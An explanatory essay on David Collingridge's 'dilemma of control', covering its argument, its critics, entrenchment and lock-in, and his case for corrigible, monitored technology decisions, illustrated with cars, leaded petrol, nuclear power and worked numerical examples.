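# The Collingridge dilemma: knowing a technology's harms while it can still be changed

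## What the dilemma says

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge made this argument in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where he called the problem the "dilemma of control". It is now a standard starting point in technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. It also appears regularly in writing on the regulation of artificial intelligence.

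Collingridge worked in the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, place him in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technical and social change affect each other, and date his active research from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. According to Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge based the dilemma mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s with nuclear power and with air and water pollution, along with a longer history of the motor car. The worry predates his work. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, points to a 1963 essay by the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who remarked that with technology the time when it is too soon to ask questions merges into the time when it is too late.

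### The argument step by step

In Collingridge's account, to avoid a technology's harms, someone must know that it does or will do harm, and someone must be able to change it to prevent that harm. The two seldom happen at the same time. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) begins its reconstruction of the argument from these two conditions.

Collingridge put this most memorably on page 11 of the book: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, he went on, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". On page 19 he wrote that people cannot know enough about a young technology's harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

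1. A young technology is easy to change.
2. While it is young, nobody can foresee its harms well enough to justify changing it.
3. The harms show only after the technology has come into wide use.
4. By then, changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.

It follows that a society can steer a technology easily only before it has a good reason to. A "horn" is one of the two bad alternatives in a dilemma. The second premise is the knowledge horn, and the fourth is the control horn. Croy reports that Collingridge himself called the knowledge horn the "prediction horn".

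The third premise connects the two horns of the dilemma. Wide use reveals the harms, but it also produces entrenchment, the state in which other technologies, firms and habits have adjusted to the technology and would have to change with it. So while a society waits for better evidence, acting on that evidence becomes harder. There would be no dilemma if a laboratory test could reveal the harm in advance, or if people could use a technology widely without coming to depend on it.

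The two quoted versions also differ in strength. On page 11 Collingridge wrote that the need for change "cannot be foreseen". On page 19 he made the more careful claim that early knowledge is not enough to warrant control, which allows for hunches, warnings and partial evidence. In this second version, the dilemma depends partly on how much proof a society demands before it acts.

The careful version can be made precise with two dates. The first is when people know enough about a harm to justify acting. The second is when the early window closes and the technology can no longer be changed easily. Collingridge claims that the first date usually comes after the second. When it comes before, a society can act on what it knows, and whether it does so depends on will and competence.

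### The motor car

Collingridge's example, which Croy retells, compares the motor car in 1908 with that of Collingridge's day. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the dependence on a fuel that would run out, or the ways the car would rearrange social life.

Hansard (1908), the official report of debates in the British Parliament, gives some idea of what people did worry about that year. In July 1908, one member asked the government to consider warning manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of more than twenty miles an hour. Another complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces, and suggested banning from the public highway any motor vehicle capable of more than fifteen. Either rule would have made the car a different machine, and would have disturbed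 very few people by later standards. Britain had about 8,000 cars at the start of the twentieth century and 21 million at its end, according to Tring Local History Museum's *Roads, and Those in Tring*.

Those 21 million cars separate the two halves of the example. *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2018) uses the car to show how a technology's success can cause harm. A single car would be no problem, but millions of them brought road deaths, damaging emissions and growing trouble over oil, and contributed to climate change. The same growth made the car hard to alter. *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles* (Schippl, 2024) explains that as a technology spreads, regulations, skills, habits and investments grow up around it. A rule that would have affected a few thousand motorists in the 1900s would, by the end of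 the century, have affected the way much of the country got to work.

The example simplifies the history a little, because people in the 1900s did know about some of the car's harms. Hansard (1906) records a member describing the dust from motor traffic as a danger to health and property, and the minister replying that he had passed such complaints to the Royal Commission on Motor Cars. According to a press report of the time, *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, the Commission then recommended abolishing the twenty-mile limit for light cars and taxing motor cars more heavily to pay for better roads. Better roads would have dealt with much of the dust, but they presumably also made driving more attractive. If so, the remedy for the dust helped to cause the harms that people had not foreseen. The knowledge horn of the dilemma still holds in a weaker form, since early observers saw some harms but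 missed others that turned out to matter a great deal.

### What the argument takes for granted

In an earlier article, *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt identified three assumptions in the argument, each of which later critics have questioned.

One assumption behind the dilemma is that a technology has an early stage and a late stage, and moves between them along a fairly straight line from research to market. Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge did not define "early" and "late" very precisely, and that he presupposed that a technology is much easier to control at the research end than at the market end.

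To control a technology, people need to know its consequences, but they can learn these only as the technology develops. Collingridge wrote that a technology's future development "cannot be foreseen in any detail" because it depends on too many unknown factors.

The last concerns power. The argument needs somebody to control the technology, and Liebert and Schmidt take this to be an actor outside it, such as a politician with the authority to make and enforce laws. That actor's influence is large at the start and shrinks until little is left. The researchers and engineers who shape a technology from within have little role in this account. Liebert and Schmidt also note that Collingridge sometimes uses the passive voice, which conveniently leaves the controller unnamed.

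All of these are matters of degree, and so are the four premises. Croy writes the dilemma out as a strict either/or: a technology is either at an early stage, when control is impossible because nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when control is not feasible because change is too expensive. The argument works only if there is no third case, and Croy thinks there plainly is one. For many technologies, perhaps most, people can make reliable predictions up to a point. He asks whether the electric car of 1990 was a new technology in the sense that the motor car of 1908 was. Nobody could foresee all the electric car's consequences, but eighty years of experience with cars made them much easier to forecast.

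Schippl describes knowledge as building up over time without ever becoming complete, so the practical question is how much uncertainty is acceptable for each kind of action. A labelling rule needs less evidence than a ban. Technologies also become harder to change gradually, and at different rates. Parson, reviewing about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread but varies considerably in severity from one risk to another. He adds that the tension can be described without reference to timing. In a model by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, nobody knows exactly what level of catch a fishery can sustain, and political pressure repeatedly resolves the uncertainty in favour of larger catches. This combination of uncertainty and political interest can cause problems at any date. Collingridge added the sequence,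 so his version is only as strong as the claim that, for a given technology, knowledge of its harms arrives after it has become hard to change.

### Legal lag, precaution and determinism

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, distinguishes the dilemma from the "pacing problem", legal scholars' term for the complaint that law cannot keep up with technology. It treats the pacing problem as a separate difficulty that makes the dilemma worse. This seems right, though readers often confuse the two. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it would still not have known to legislate about exhaust fumes. Conversely, Parson notes that regulation often trails behind innovation even when everyone understands the risk, as when countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. In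 those cases politics and administration delayed the law, and foresight would not have prevented the delay.

The precautionary principle is a rule for making decisions, whereas the dilemma describes the position in which people have to make them. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions require developers to prove a technology harmless before anyone uses it. Someone can accept the dilemma without accepting either version. The Rio version applies only to threats that somebody already suspects, while the knowledge horn of the dilemma also covers harms that nobody has thought of. Under the stricter versions, developers of a young technology would need a proof that, if Collingridge was right, they could not supply. He advised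 preferring technologies that people can correct later. In practice, though, following his advice can lead to the same result as precaution. Liebert and Schmidt warn that anyone who took his criteria seriously might develop no new technologies at all.

The dilemma is also confused with technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. Liebert and Schmidt find the confusion understandable, since pessimism about control lends determinism some support and an entrenched technology does largely keep to its course. But the dilemma's first premise is that change is easy at the start, which a determinist has to deny. Collingridge was guarded even about the late stage. "Control may still be possible but has become very difficult, expensive and slow", he wrote on page 17. Two pages later he called control "not rarely impossible", which comes closer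 to determinism in the worst cases, but he was describing increasing difficulty, not a law of nature. Parson regards the extreme reading, that adequate control can never succeed, as refuted by history. Since the 1970s the United States and other industrial democracies have cut many known environmental burdens and limited the risks of newer technologies.

### Living with the dilemma

Collingridge thought that societies could manage the problem, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he never called the dilemma insurmountable. Schippl explains that he doubted forecasting would ever become reliable enough, so he set aside the problem of knowledge and worked on the problem of control. He advised societies to avoid depending too heavily on any new technology, to move in small steps that are fairly easy to reverse, and to keep watching for signs of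 harm. In Nordmann's words, he envisioned "a kind of ongoing control", which would keep the dilemma from arising. Many who cite him seem to take up the problem but not his response to it. One example is the literature on responsible innovation, a policy programme that asks researchers and funders to anticipate the effects of their work and respond to what they learn. Genus and Stirling find that this literature refers to the dilemma constantly but engages rather little with the rest of his thought.

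There are four competing responses to the dilemma. Collingridge's own is to keep technology correctable by choosing options whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo easily. Advocates of early shaping want researchers, funders and the public to influence a technology's direction while it is still open, even though their knowledge is partial. Others would learn by using the technology and adjust the pace of adoption to what they learn. Nordmann rejects the framing because, in his view, treating the dilemma as a problem to be solved wrongly assumes that people can design the future.

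## Why Collingridge thought prediction fails and change grows costly

In the early 1970s, better forecasting was the obvious way out of the dilemma. If analysts could work out a technology's effects before it spread, governments could act while the technology was still easy to change. The United States Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 with roughly this purpose. Parson concludes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that technology assessment rarely informed decisions in advance. Assessors moved on to easier questions, or assessment became little more than a procedural requirement.

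Parson attributes part of the problem to differences in how benefits and harms reach people. An innovation's benefits are usually concrete and quick, and they go to particular buyers and firms. The harms tend to come later and unexpectedly, and to be spread thinly across everyone. A company therefore has good reason to study the benefits before launch, but nobody has as good a reason to study the harms.

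As Croy reads him, Collingridge believed that most attempts to solve the dilemma had concentrated on prediction and were bound to fail, for reasons more basic than incentives. For example, to warn about lead in petrol, a forecaster in 1908 would have had to foresee how many people would drive, that stronger engines would suffer from "knock" (fuel igniting at the wrong moment), that a researcher would find in 1921 that a lead compound stopped it, and that small doses of lead harm the people who breathe them. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science whose work Collingridge built on, argued that predicting a discovery in any detail amounts to making it. By his argument, nobody could have foreseen the 1921 discovery.

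Even without new discoveries, errors in a forecast accumulate. Suppose a forecast rests on five independent judgements, each with a 70% chance of being right (invented figures). The chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Koomey (2016), in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today*, explains that predictions work only when a system keeps the same structure over time and there are no surprises. Physical systems can meet these conditions, but almost no economic system does. Koomey's examples are forecasts of oil prices, electricity demand and the cost of nuclear power. This supports Collingridge more for some harms than for others. In 1908 a chemist could have measured what came out of a car's exhaust pipe, but it was hard to predict how many cars there would be.

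### Fallibilism and the attack on justification

Popper argued that a single observation can refute a general theory, but no number of observations can prove one. Seeing a million white swans does not prove that all swans are white, because the next one might be black. On this view, science advances because researchers propose theories and then try hard to refute them. This is a form of fallibilism, the broader position that any belief might turn out to be wrong, however good the evidence for it.

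Collingridge applied fallibilism to decisions. Genus and Stirling explain that he regarded error as an unavoidable part of being human. He opposed what he called "justificationism", the view that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. A minister who accepts that standard when deciding about a new technology can either do nothing or present incomplete evidence as complete. Genus and Stirling stress the second danger, because officials who must show that a decision is right come under strong pressure to play down what they do not know.

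Fallibilism alone does not establish the knowledge horn of the dilemma, though. Someone can accept that every forecast might be wrong and still think some forecasts are much better than others. Popper himself preferred theories that had survived severe tests. Collingridge also had to show that, early in a technology's life, people know too little to tell which forecasts are better.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in technology than in science. A physicist can quickly drop a refuted theory, but a country that has built twenty power stations on a refuted assumption cannot quickly replace them. Trial and error therefore works in technology only where mistakes are easy to correct, which is why Collingridge put so much effort into the control half of the dilemma.

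### Ignorance, and the Bayesian reply

Under risk, a person can list the possible outcomes of a choice and give each a probability, as a casino can with roulette. Under uncertainty, the person can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for giving them probabilities. Under ignorance, the list is incomplete. Collingridge held that people decide about young technologies under ignorance. Croy points out that Collingridge used "ignorance" in two ways. In his decision theory, it meant being unable to know every possible future state of the world. When he discussed actual technologies, it meant being unable to predict their consequences well enough to justify controlling them, which is a much weaker condition.

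Bayesian decision theory handles all of these situations as if they were risk. The decision-maker gives each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Here is the calculation for an imaginary fuel additive, with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 0.90 | +100 | +90 |
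| Moderate harm | 0.09 | −200 | −18 |
| Severe harm | 0.01 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +62 |

Doing without the additive is worth 0, so using it scores higher. Now suppose using it also has a 0.5% chance of an outcome worth −20,000 that nobody has thought of. The correct total is then 0.995 × 62 − 0.005 × 20,000, or about −38, which makes doing without the additive the better choice. The analysts cannot make this correction because they do not know that an outcome is missing.

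New evidence may not help either. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying its earlier probability by a factor that depends on how well it predicted the evidence. A hypothesis nobody has listed has, in effect, an earlier probability of zero, so no evidence can raise it. Collingridge concluded that nobody can maximise expected gain early on. Genus and Stirling agree and call methods that try to do so "deeply misleading", because a single total hides how much is unknown. They add that these methods have become more prominent since his time.

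Bayesians reasonably reply that a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so it does not require a record of past frequencies. Analysts can add a row labelled "something we have not thought of" and base its probability on how often comparable technologies have produced nasty surprises. In the example, if the surprise would be worth −20,000, the additive stops being worthwhile once the probability of the surprise passes about 0.3%. This gives the decision-maker a threshold to judge the risk against. Anyone who permits the additive without naming a probability is still acting as though it were low enough.

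The reply's weak point is that nobody can say what evidence "something else" would produce, so nobody knows what to monitor or how to update the figure in the extra row. Croy still sides more with the Bayesians. He thinks many technologies are partly predictable, so he faults Collingridge for neglecting risk, perhaps because Collingridge disliked Bayesian methods. His criticism seems fair for technologies that closely resemble existing ones. For a really new technology, that figure is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the decision in the example.

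### Lindblom's incrementalism

If nobody can justify a large decision in advance, one option is to make only small ones. Collingridge got this idea from Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist whose 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" defended the way officials actually work. Genus and Stirling identify two elements in the idea. First, policymakers change the existing state of affairs a little at a time, though the small changes can add up to a large one. Second, the groups affected by a policy keep pressing their own interests and adjusting to one another, which catches many of the worst mistakes a central planner would make without requiring any participant to understand the whole problem.

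In *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), Collingridge tested Lindblom's incrementalism on nuclear power and found that it failed. A reactor programme is one very large commitment, so the competing groups have no small steps to adjust. Collingridge still kept to Lindblom's approach and concluded that societies should avoid technologies they cannot adopt incrementally. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he added that learning by trial and error requires interest groups that share power and can each veto a decision.

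This condition is demanding, and a group with a veto can block the removal of a harmful technology as well as the introduction of a new one. Genus and Stirling raise a related worry about climate change, which seems to require fast and extensive change. They suggest that many small steps might occasionally add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

### Earlier warnings

Several writers had already described parts of the problem. According to Nordmann, Blumenberg's 1963 remark about questions that come too soon and then too late appeared in an essay on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's view of technology. According to *Technology*, a chapter on technology's optimists and pessimists, the French social thinker Jacques Ellul thought more technology could cure individual problems such as pollution. His larger objection was to technological reason itself, roughly the habit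 of looking for the most efficient means to everything. On that view, a society could control each of its technologies well and still have the main problem.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. This complicates the dilemma. Collingridge's argument depends on people recognising a harm once it appears, but people who have grown up with a technology may no longer count some of its effects as harms.

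Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" came out in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980), the same year as Collingridge's book. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes its claim that people have "the greatest latitude of choice" when they first introduce a technique. Afterwards, Winner wrote, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". This is almost exactly the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma, but Winner's argument does not depend on harms being hard to predict. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester from the University of California, which suited large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. It was easy to predict that the machine would replace farm workers. In cases like this, the early choice goes wrong because it is made by people who don't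 bear the harm.

### Entrenchment

Collingridge's account of why established technologies are hard to control starts with entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Collingridge's example was lead in petrol, also the subject of a thesis he supervised at Aston (McEvoy, 1979). Car makers had built engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refiners relied on lead to supply it, so neither industry could easily change without the other.

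Genus and Stirling relate entrenchment to "lock-in", a term they take from the economist Brian Arthur. Arthur studied technologies that become more attractive as more people use them, because costs fall, skills improve, and compatible products appear. This can end the early period when change is easy. Suppose an old type of engine is worth 10 to each driver, plus 1 for every million people who use the same type, since they support garages and fuel stations. A better type is worth 15, plus the same bonus for its own users. If the old type already has more than 5 million users and the better type has none, the old type is worth more to a driver choosing between them.

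- With 2 million drivers on the old type, it is worth 12 to each of them. A driver who switches alone gets 15, so people switch without any help.
- With 10 million drivers, the old type is worth 20. A driver who switches alone still gets only 15, so nobody moves, although everyone would get 25 if they all moved together.

The opportunity for change ends at 5 million drivers, even if nobody behaves badly or resists change. The example also shows that late control may be easier than it looks. If the only obstacle is that nobody wants to go first, a law can remove it by making everyone switch at once. Collingridge had in mind a more expensive change, in which people must also replace the engines and refineries.

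Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extends the idea to institutions, arguing that industrial economies became locked into fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together and reinforced each other. Parson puts more weight on interests, arguing that by the time a harm is clear, the technology has gathered groups that want it to continue. These explanations call for different responses, because replacing a refinery takes money and time, while overcoming a group's opposition requires outvoting it or buying it off.

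### Competition

Rivalry between firms, states or trading blocs makes a technology harder to change, because anyone who holds back may lose ground to those who carry on. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought that when rivals all assume a particular technology will dominate, they compete to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. This leaves fewer options for everyone and fewer influential people inclined to criticise.

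MIRVs are one example. They are nuclear warheads that share a single missile but can each strike a different target. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the idea took shape in the United States between 1960 and 1964. The Americans deployed MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued that political leaders who were strong enough could generally stop a major weapon at any stage of its development. It considered MIRVs a special case, so closely tied to the arms race that controlling them might require slowing the whole race.

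The Americans had at least six years between the idea and its deployment, when no rival had the weapon and no missile force depended on it, but they still went ahead. Competition can therefore stop a country from changing course while it is still easy, as well as making change harder later.

### The hedging circle

One chapter of Collingridge's 1980 book covers energy planning and a trap he called the "hedging circle". Planners assume high growth in demand to be safe, and build to meet it. The new supply then encourages the growth they assumed. The numbers in the following example are invented.

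1. A country's peak demand for electricity is 50 gigawatts. Its planners think demand in ten years could be anywhere from 60 to 84 gigawatts, and treat every figure in that range as equally likely.
2. They reckon that each gigawatt of shortage would cost 10 units, because of blackouts and lost production, and that each gigawatt of surplus would cost 2. The lowest expected cost comes from building enough to have a 10/(10 + 2), or 83%, chance of meeting demand. That means planning for 80 gigawatts, well above the midpoint of 72.
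3. They build the stations. At the old prices, demand would have reached 66 gigawatts.
4. Some of the new stations stand idle. Since they cost little to run, any tariff above the running cost brings in money, so the utility offers cheap electric heating. Households buy heaters and builders install less insulation. Demand rises to 78 gigawatts.
5. The planners compare 78 with their forecast of 80 and conclude that they were right to within 3%. Compared with 66, they were 21% too high. The next forecast starts from 78.

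The arithmetic is correct throughout, and each step is reasonable given the one before. The planners' mistake is to treat demand as something they only forecast, when their own building programme helps determine it. Later observation cannot correct them, because nobody sees the 66.

The circle continues because shortages are costly, and how costly they are depends partly on what the planners have already chosen. If they can only respond by building a large station that takes ten years, a shortage can last for ten years. If they could add small plants or insulate homes within a year or two, a shortage might cost 2 units per gigawatt instead of 10, and under the same rule they would plan for 72. Genus and Stirling explain that reliance on a few types of large station made further expansion look like the safer mistake. Energy efficiency and smaller, decentralised supply looked riskier than they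 were.

Planners still face this imbalance, for example when they forecast how much electricity AI data centres will use. A high forecast wastes investment and burdens customers, while a low one raises the risk of blackouts (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, 2026). Lovins (2025) recalls a similar episode in 1999, when the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020 and that the country needed far more coal-fired power stations. Many people believed the claim, which turned out to be badly wrong.

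There is some evidence against the circle. According to RMI, an American energy research organisation, poor forecasts in past decades have left electricity customers paying billions of dollars a year for power plants they do not need. If cheap supply always created its own demand, those plants would be needed. Step 4 of the example can therefore fail, and when it does, planners can see the overbuilding and learn from it. The circle is probably most dangerous where a single body both forecasts demand and can stimulate it.

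### Long lead times and large scale

The longer a technology takes to build, the further ahead its planners must forecast. If they expect demand to grow by 4% a year and it actually grows by 2%, their forecast will be about 6% too high after three years and 34% too high after fifteen. *Reversing scorched earth policies in the electricity sector Part 2*, a newsletter article about Britain, says power planners have to allow ten or even fifteen years for planning and construction, and then at least ten years of operation. It also repeats a colleague's remark that Britain's state electricity board in the 1970s and 1980s was as bad at forecasting demand as it was at building power stations.

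Long lead times also delay the evidence. A country that orders one reactor a year, each taking ten years to build, will have ten on order before the first one produces any electricity. If the design has a fault that shows only in use, the country will already be paying for ten reactors that have it. Nuclear power was Collingridge's main example of this problem, and in his 1983 book he followed its history in Britain, the United States and France. He judged the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, to be even less flexible than ordinary reactors, and recommended ending work on it.

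Engineers build large systems because each unit of output usually costs less, but Collingridge argued that large, capital-intensive systems also take longer and cost more to correct if the decision to build them turns out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling list the cases he used: system-built high-rise housing, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA grounded the entire shuttle fleet until September 1988, which shows the risk of relying on one large system.

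Large scale can also make control easier, which Collingridge's cases tend to obscure. Parson observes that a few nuclear plants with technically competent operators are easier to monitor than millions of scattered sources of pollution, and that lessons spread quickly among them. Engineers can also build in several layers of protection. Both Parson and Collingridge can be right, because Parson is writing about preventing accidents, whereas Collingridge was mostly concerned with reversing a commitment. A country may run its reactors very safely and still find it extremely expensive to give them up.

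Large, centralised systems also have political advantages, because they suit governments that want central control and provide steady work for the experts who run them. The features that make these systems hard to correct may therefore be part of why they were chosen. If so, pointing out the inflexibility will not be enough to change the decision.

### The dogmatism of experts

The people who know most about a technology have often spent their careers on it. Collingridge thought that this made them too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and that their advice tended to serve the large organisations that commissioned it. Genus and Stirling describe the institutional reasons he gave: some interests can afford far more expertise than others, official secrecy protects important facts from criticism, and a few people can dominate a field. The American scientist Robert Kehoe dominated research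 on lead from the 1930s, and his findings became the basis for a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

Collingridge did not expect experts to be neutral, and saw "nothing wrong" in scientists acting as advocates. He expected them to disagree and wanted institutions that could make use of the disagreement, much as Popper wanted scientists to attack each other's theories. Making use of it requires critics with money, access to data and independence from the industry. Genus and Stirling find him weak on how to arrange this, since he did not explain how to decide whom a technology affects or how those people could gain real influence over decisions.

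Dogmatism delays the discovery of a mistake, whereas obstacles like entrenchment and large scale make a known mistake expensive to fix. Dogmatism therefore belongs partly to the knowledge side of the dilemma. A society is slow to understand a harm partly because the future is hard to predict and partly because of how it funds and protects its experts. Better institutions could reduce the second source of delay even if prediction did not improve.

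## Collingridge's remedy: decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge expected societies to keep making bad decisions about technology, so he wanted their decisions to be "corrigible", or easy to correct. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can eliminate quickly and at little expense.

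Put together, his advice amounts to a procedure:

1. List the available options, including the unfashionable ones.
2. For each option, ask how anyone would find out that it was a mistake, how long that would take, what it would cost in the meantime, and what it would cost to fix.
3. Prefer options whose mistakes people would find soon and fix cheaply. If nobody can estimate the cost of fixing a mistake, prefer the option with low fixed costs, because there is less to lose by abandoning it.
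4. Keep some alternatives in working order, even if this costs more.
5. Monitor the chosen technology for as long as anyone uses it, and act on the errors that turn up.

In *Critical Decision Making* (1982), Collingridge argued that planners could follow step 2 without the foresight he said nobody has. He imagined someone choosing which of two systems to steer through unpredictable surroundings. The controller cannot know which system will bring more benefit, but can know how quickly each one responds to the controls. "Flexibility is thus to be judged from the system itself", he concluded. For example, a planner can know that a reactor takes ten years to build without knowing the future demand for electricity. Genus and Stirling add that the useful knowledge can come from earlier decisions of the same kind, even when nobody has experience of the new technology.

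In 1996, Croy applied the idea to computers in education. A college can buy a program that makes teaching decisions by itself, or one that gives teachers information and leaves the decisions to them. He judged the advisory program more corrigible, because a teacher can notice a problem and adapt, sometimes after a single case. He added that this would hold only until computers matched human judgement and learning.

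### One large power station or twenty small ones

The figures in this example are invented. A country expects to need 2,000 megawatts of new generating capacity in ten years, when some old stations close. It can order one large station now, which takes ten years to build at £200 million a year. Or it can buy twenty small units of 100 megawatts each, which take two years to build and cost 20% more per megawatt. It would order four a year, starting four years from now. After six years, just before the third batch is due to be ordered, the planners learn that the country will need only 1,000 megawatts.

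| | One large station | Twenty small units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per megawatt | £1.0m | £1.2m |
| Lead time | 10 years | 2 years per unit |
| Cost of all 2,000 megawatts | £2,000m | £2,400m |
| Committed after six years | £1,200m, for an unfinished station | £960m, for eight units |
| Total cost if demand falls short | £2,000m | £1,200m |
| Idle capacity if demand falls short | 1,000 megawatts | None |

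Planners using small units order two more and stop, but planners building the large station cannot build half of it. If they cancel, they lose the £1,200 million already spent and must buy ten small units for another £1,200 million. Finishing the station costs only £800 million more, so even planners who are neither stubborn nor corrupt will finish a project they now know was a mistake.

The shortfall therefore makes the large station £800 million more expensive than the small units. If all the demand arrives, the small units are £400 million more expensive. Someone using probabilities would choose the small units if the chance of a shortfall were above one in three, since 1/3 × 800 equals 2/3 × 400. Collingridge's criteria compare the sizes of the possible mistakes without using probabilities. Wrongly choosing the large station costs 67% more than the right choice, and wrongly choosing the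 small units costs 20% more.

Small size does not protect against every kind of error, because twenty units of the same design can all have the same fault. The first four start running after six years, by which time the planners have ordered eight. A fault that appears in the first month affects those eight, but one that takes ten years to appear affects all twenty.

### How the criteria differ

Collingridge used several terms for what the small units offer, and they measure different things.

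| Term | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | How long it takes to find a mistake and put it right | The small programme adjusts at its next order |
| Control cost | The cost of applying a remedy | Almost nothing for the small units; £1,200m of replacements for the large station |
| Corrigibility | How easily people can find and fix one mistaken decision | High for the small units |
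| Controllability | How effectively, cheaply and quickly society can redirect a technology's whole course | Uncertain, since twenty gas-fired units can still leave a country dependent on gas |
| Flexibility | Whether other options remain available | Later batches could be of a different type |
| Insensitivity to error | How little a wrong choice costs compared with the right one, provided people can find and fix it fast | An excess cost of 20% for the small units, against 67% |

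On page 38 of his 1980 book, Collingridge treated three rules as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. Genus and Stirling separate correcting a decision from controlling a technology, and everyday cases support this distinction. A car maker can recall a faulty brake within months, but no country could end its dependence on cars that quickly. A country can also keep its options open even when its individual decisions are hard to correct. If it has several types of power station, it can give up one type, even if each station was an expensive commitment.

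Croy objects that "keep your options open" makes no sense as a rule, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number available is always practically infinite. He thinks that only desirable options matter and that identifying them requires prediction. A narrower version of the rule still holds, which is that an alternative is worth keeping if it does the same job as the chosen one and is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Planners can often judge this without knowing what the failure will be.

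Collingridge used "control cost" in two senses. On page 33 he defined it as the cost of applying a remedy, which is low when a decision is easy to correct. Five pages later he wrote that people usually pay for high corrigibility with "high control costs", which makes sense only if he meant the cost of keeping control available. In the example, this is the extra £400 million the country pays for small units if the forecast proves right and it never needs the flexibility.

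### Signs of inflexibility

In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge looked for features that planners could check before committing themselves. Genus and Stirling list four:

- **Long lead time.** Evidence about the finished technology arrives late, often after further orders.
- **Large unit size.** Planners get few trials to learn from and cannot build part of a unit.
- **Capital intensity.** Most of the money goes before the technology does any work. Since running it is then comparatively cheap, owners have a reason to keep a mistake going.
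- **Special infrastructure.** Factories, canals or launch pads that serve one technology lose most of their value without it.

Collingridge's cases included system-built tower blocks. In the 1950s and 1960s, British councils built these from large concrete panels made in factories, which needed long runs of orders to pay for themselves. The government encouraged councils with subsidies that increased with a building's height. In May 1968, a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block in east London, brought down one corner of the building and killed four people. Tenants had lived there for only two months, but councils already had many other panel-built blocks to inspect and strengthen. If a single house had had an equally serious fault, a council could have rebuilt it fairly cheaply. The case fits well with one lesson that Genus and Stirling take from Collingridge,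 that governments should avoid using subsidies to favour a particular technology.

The space shuttle had all four features. President Nixon approved it in 1972 and it first flew in 1981. NASA meant it to replace most of the country's disposable rockets and planned 24 flights a year, but never managed more than nine. When NASA grounded the fleet in 1986, many satellites had to wait because the United States had been winding down production of disposable rockets. To avoid this, the country would have had to pay to keep a rocket production line open in 1984, when the shuttle was flying regularly and the spending would have looked wasteful.

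Collingridge also studied large irrigation schemes in developing countries, which involve a similar commitment. A dam and its main canals must be mostly built before they can water many fields. Over many years, seepage from the canals can raise the water table and bring salt to the surface, and by then villages and farms depend on the supply. By contrast, a farmer with a well can stop pumping, although thousands of wells can exhaust an aquifer.

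Britain ordered Dungeness B, its first advanced gas-cooled nuclear reactor station, in 1965, and the station first supplied electricity in 1983. By 1970 Britain had ordered four more stations of the same general type. It had drawings, estimates and a small prototype to guide those orders, but no full-size station in operation.

All of these large projects went badly, so they cannot show how often large projects go well. They are better evidence of how a mistake leads to a heavy loss, which happened in a similar way in each case even though the technologies have little in common.

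### Monitoring by people who disagree

Choosing an option that can be corrected achieves little if nobody looks for mistakes. Collingridge defined monitoring as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". This is broader than the usual evaluation, which checks whether a technology does its job. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted monitoring to continue even for entrenched technologies, since any judgement that a technology is flexible might be wrong.

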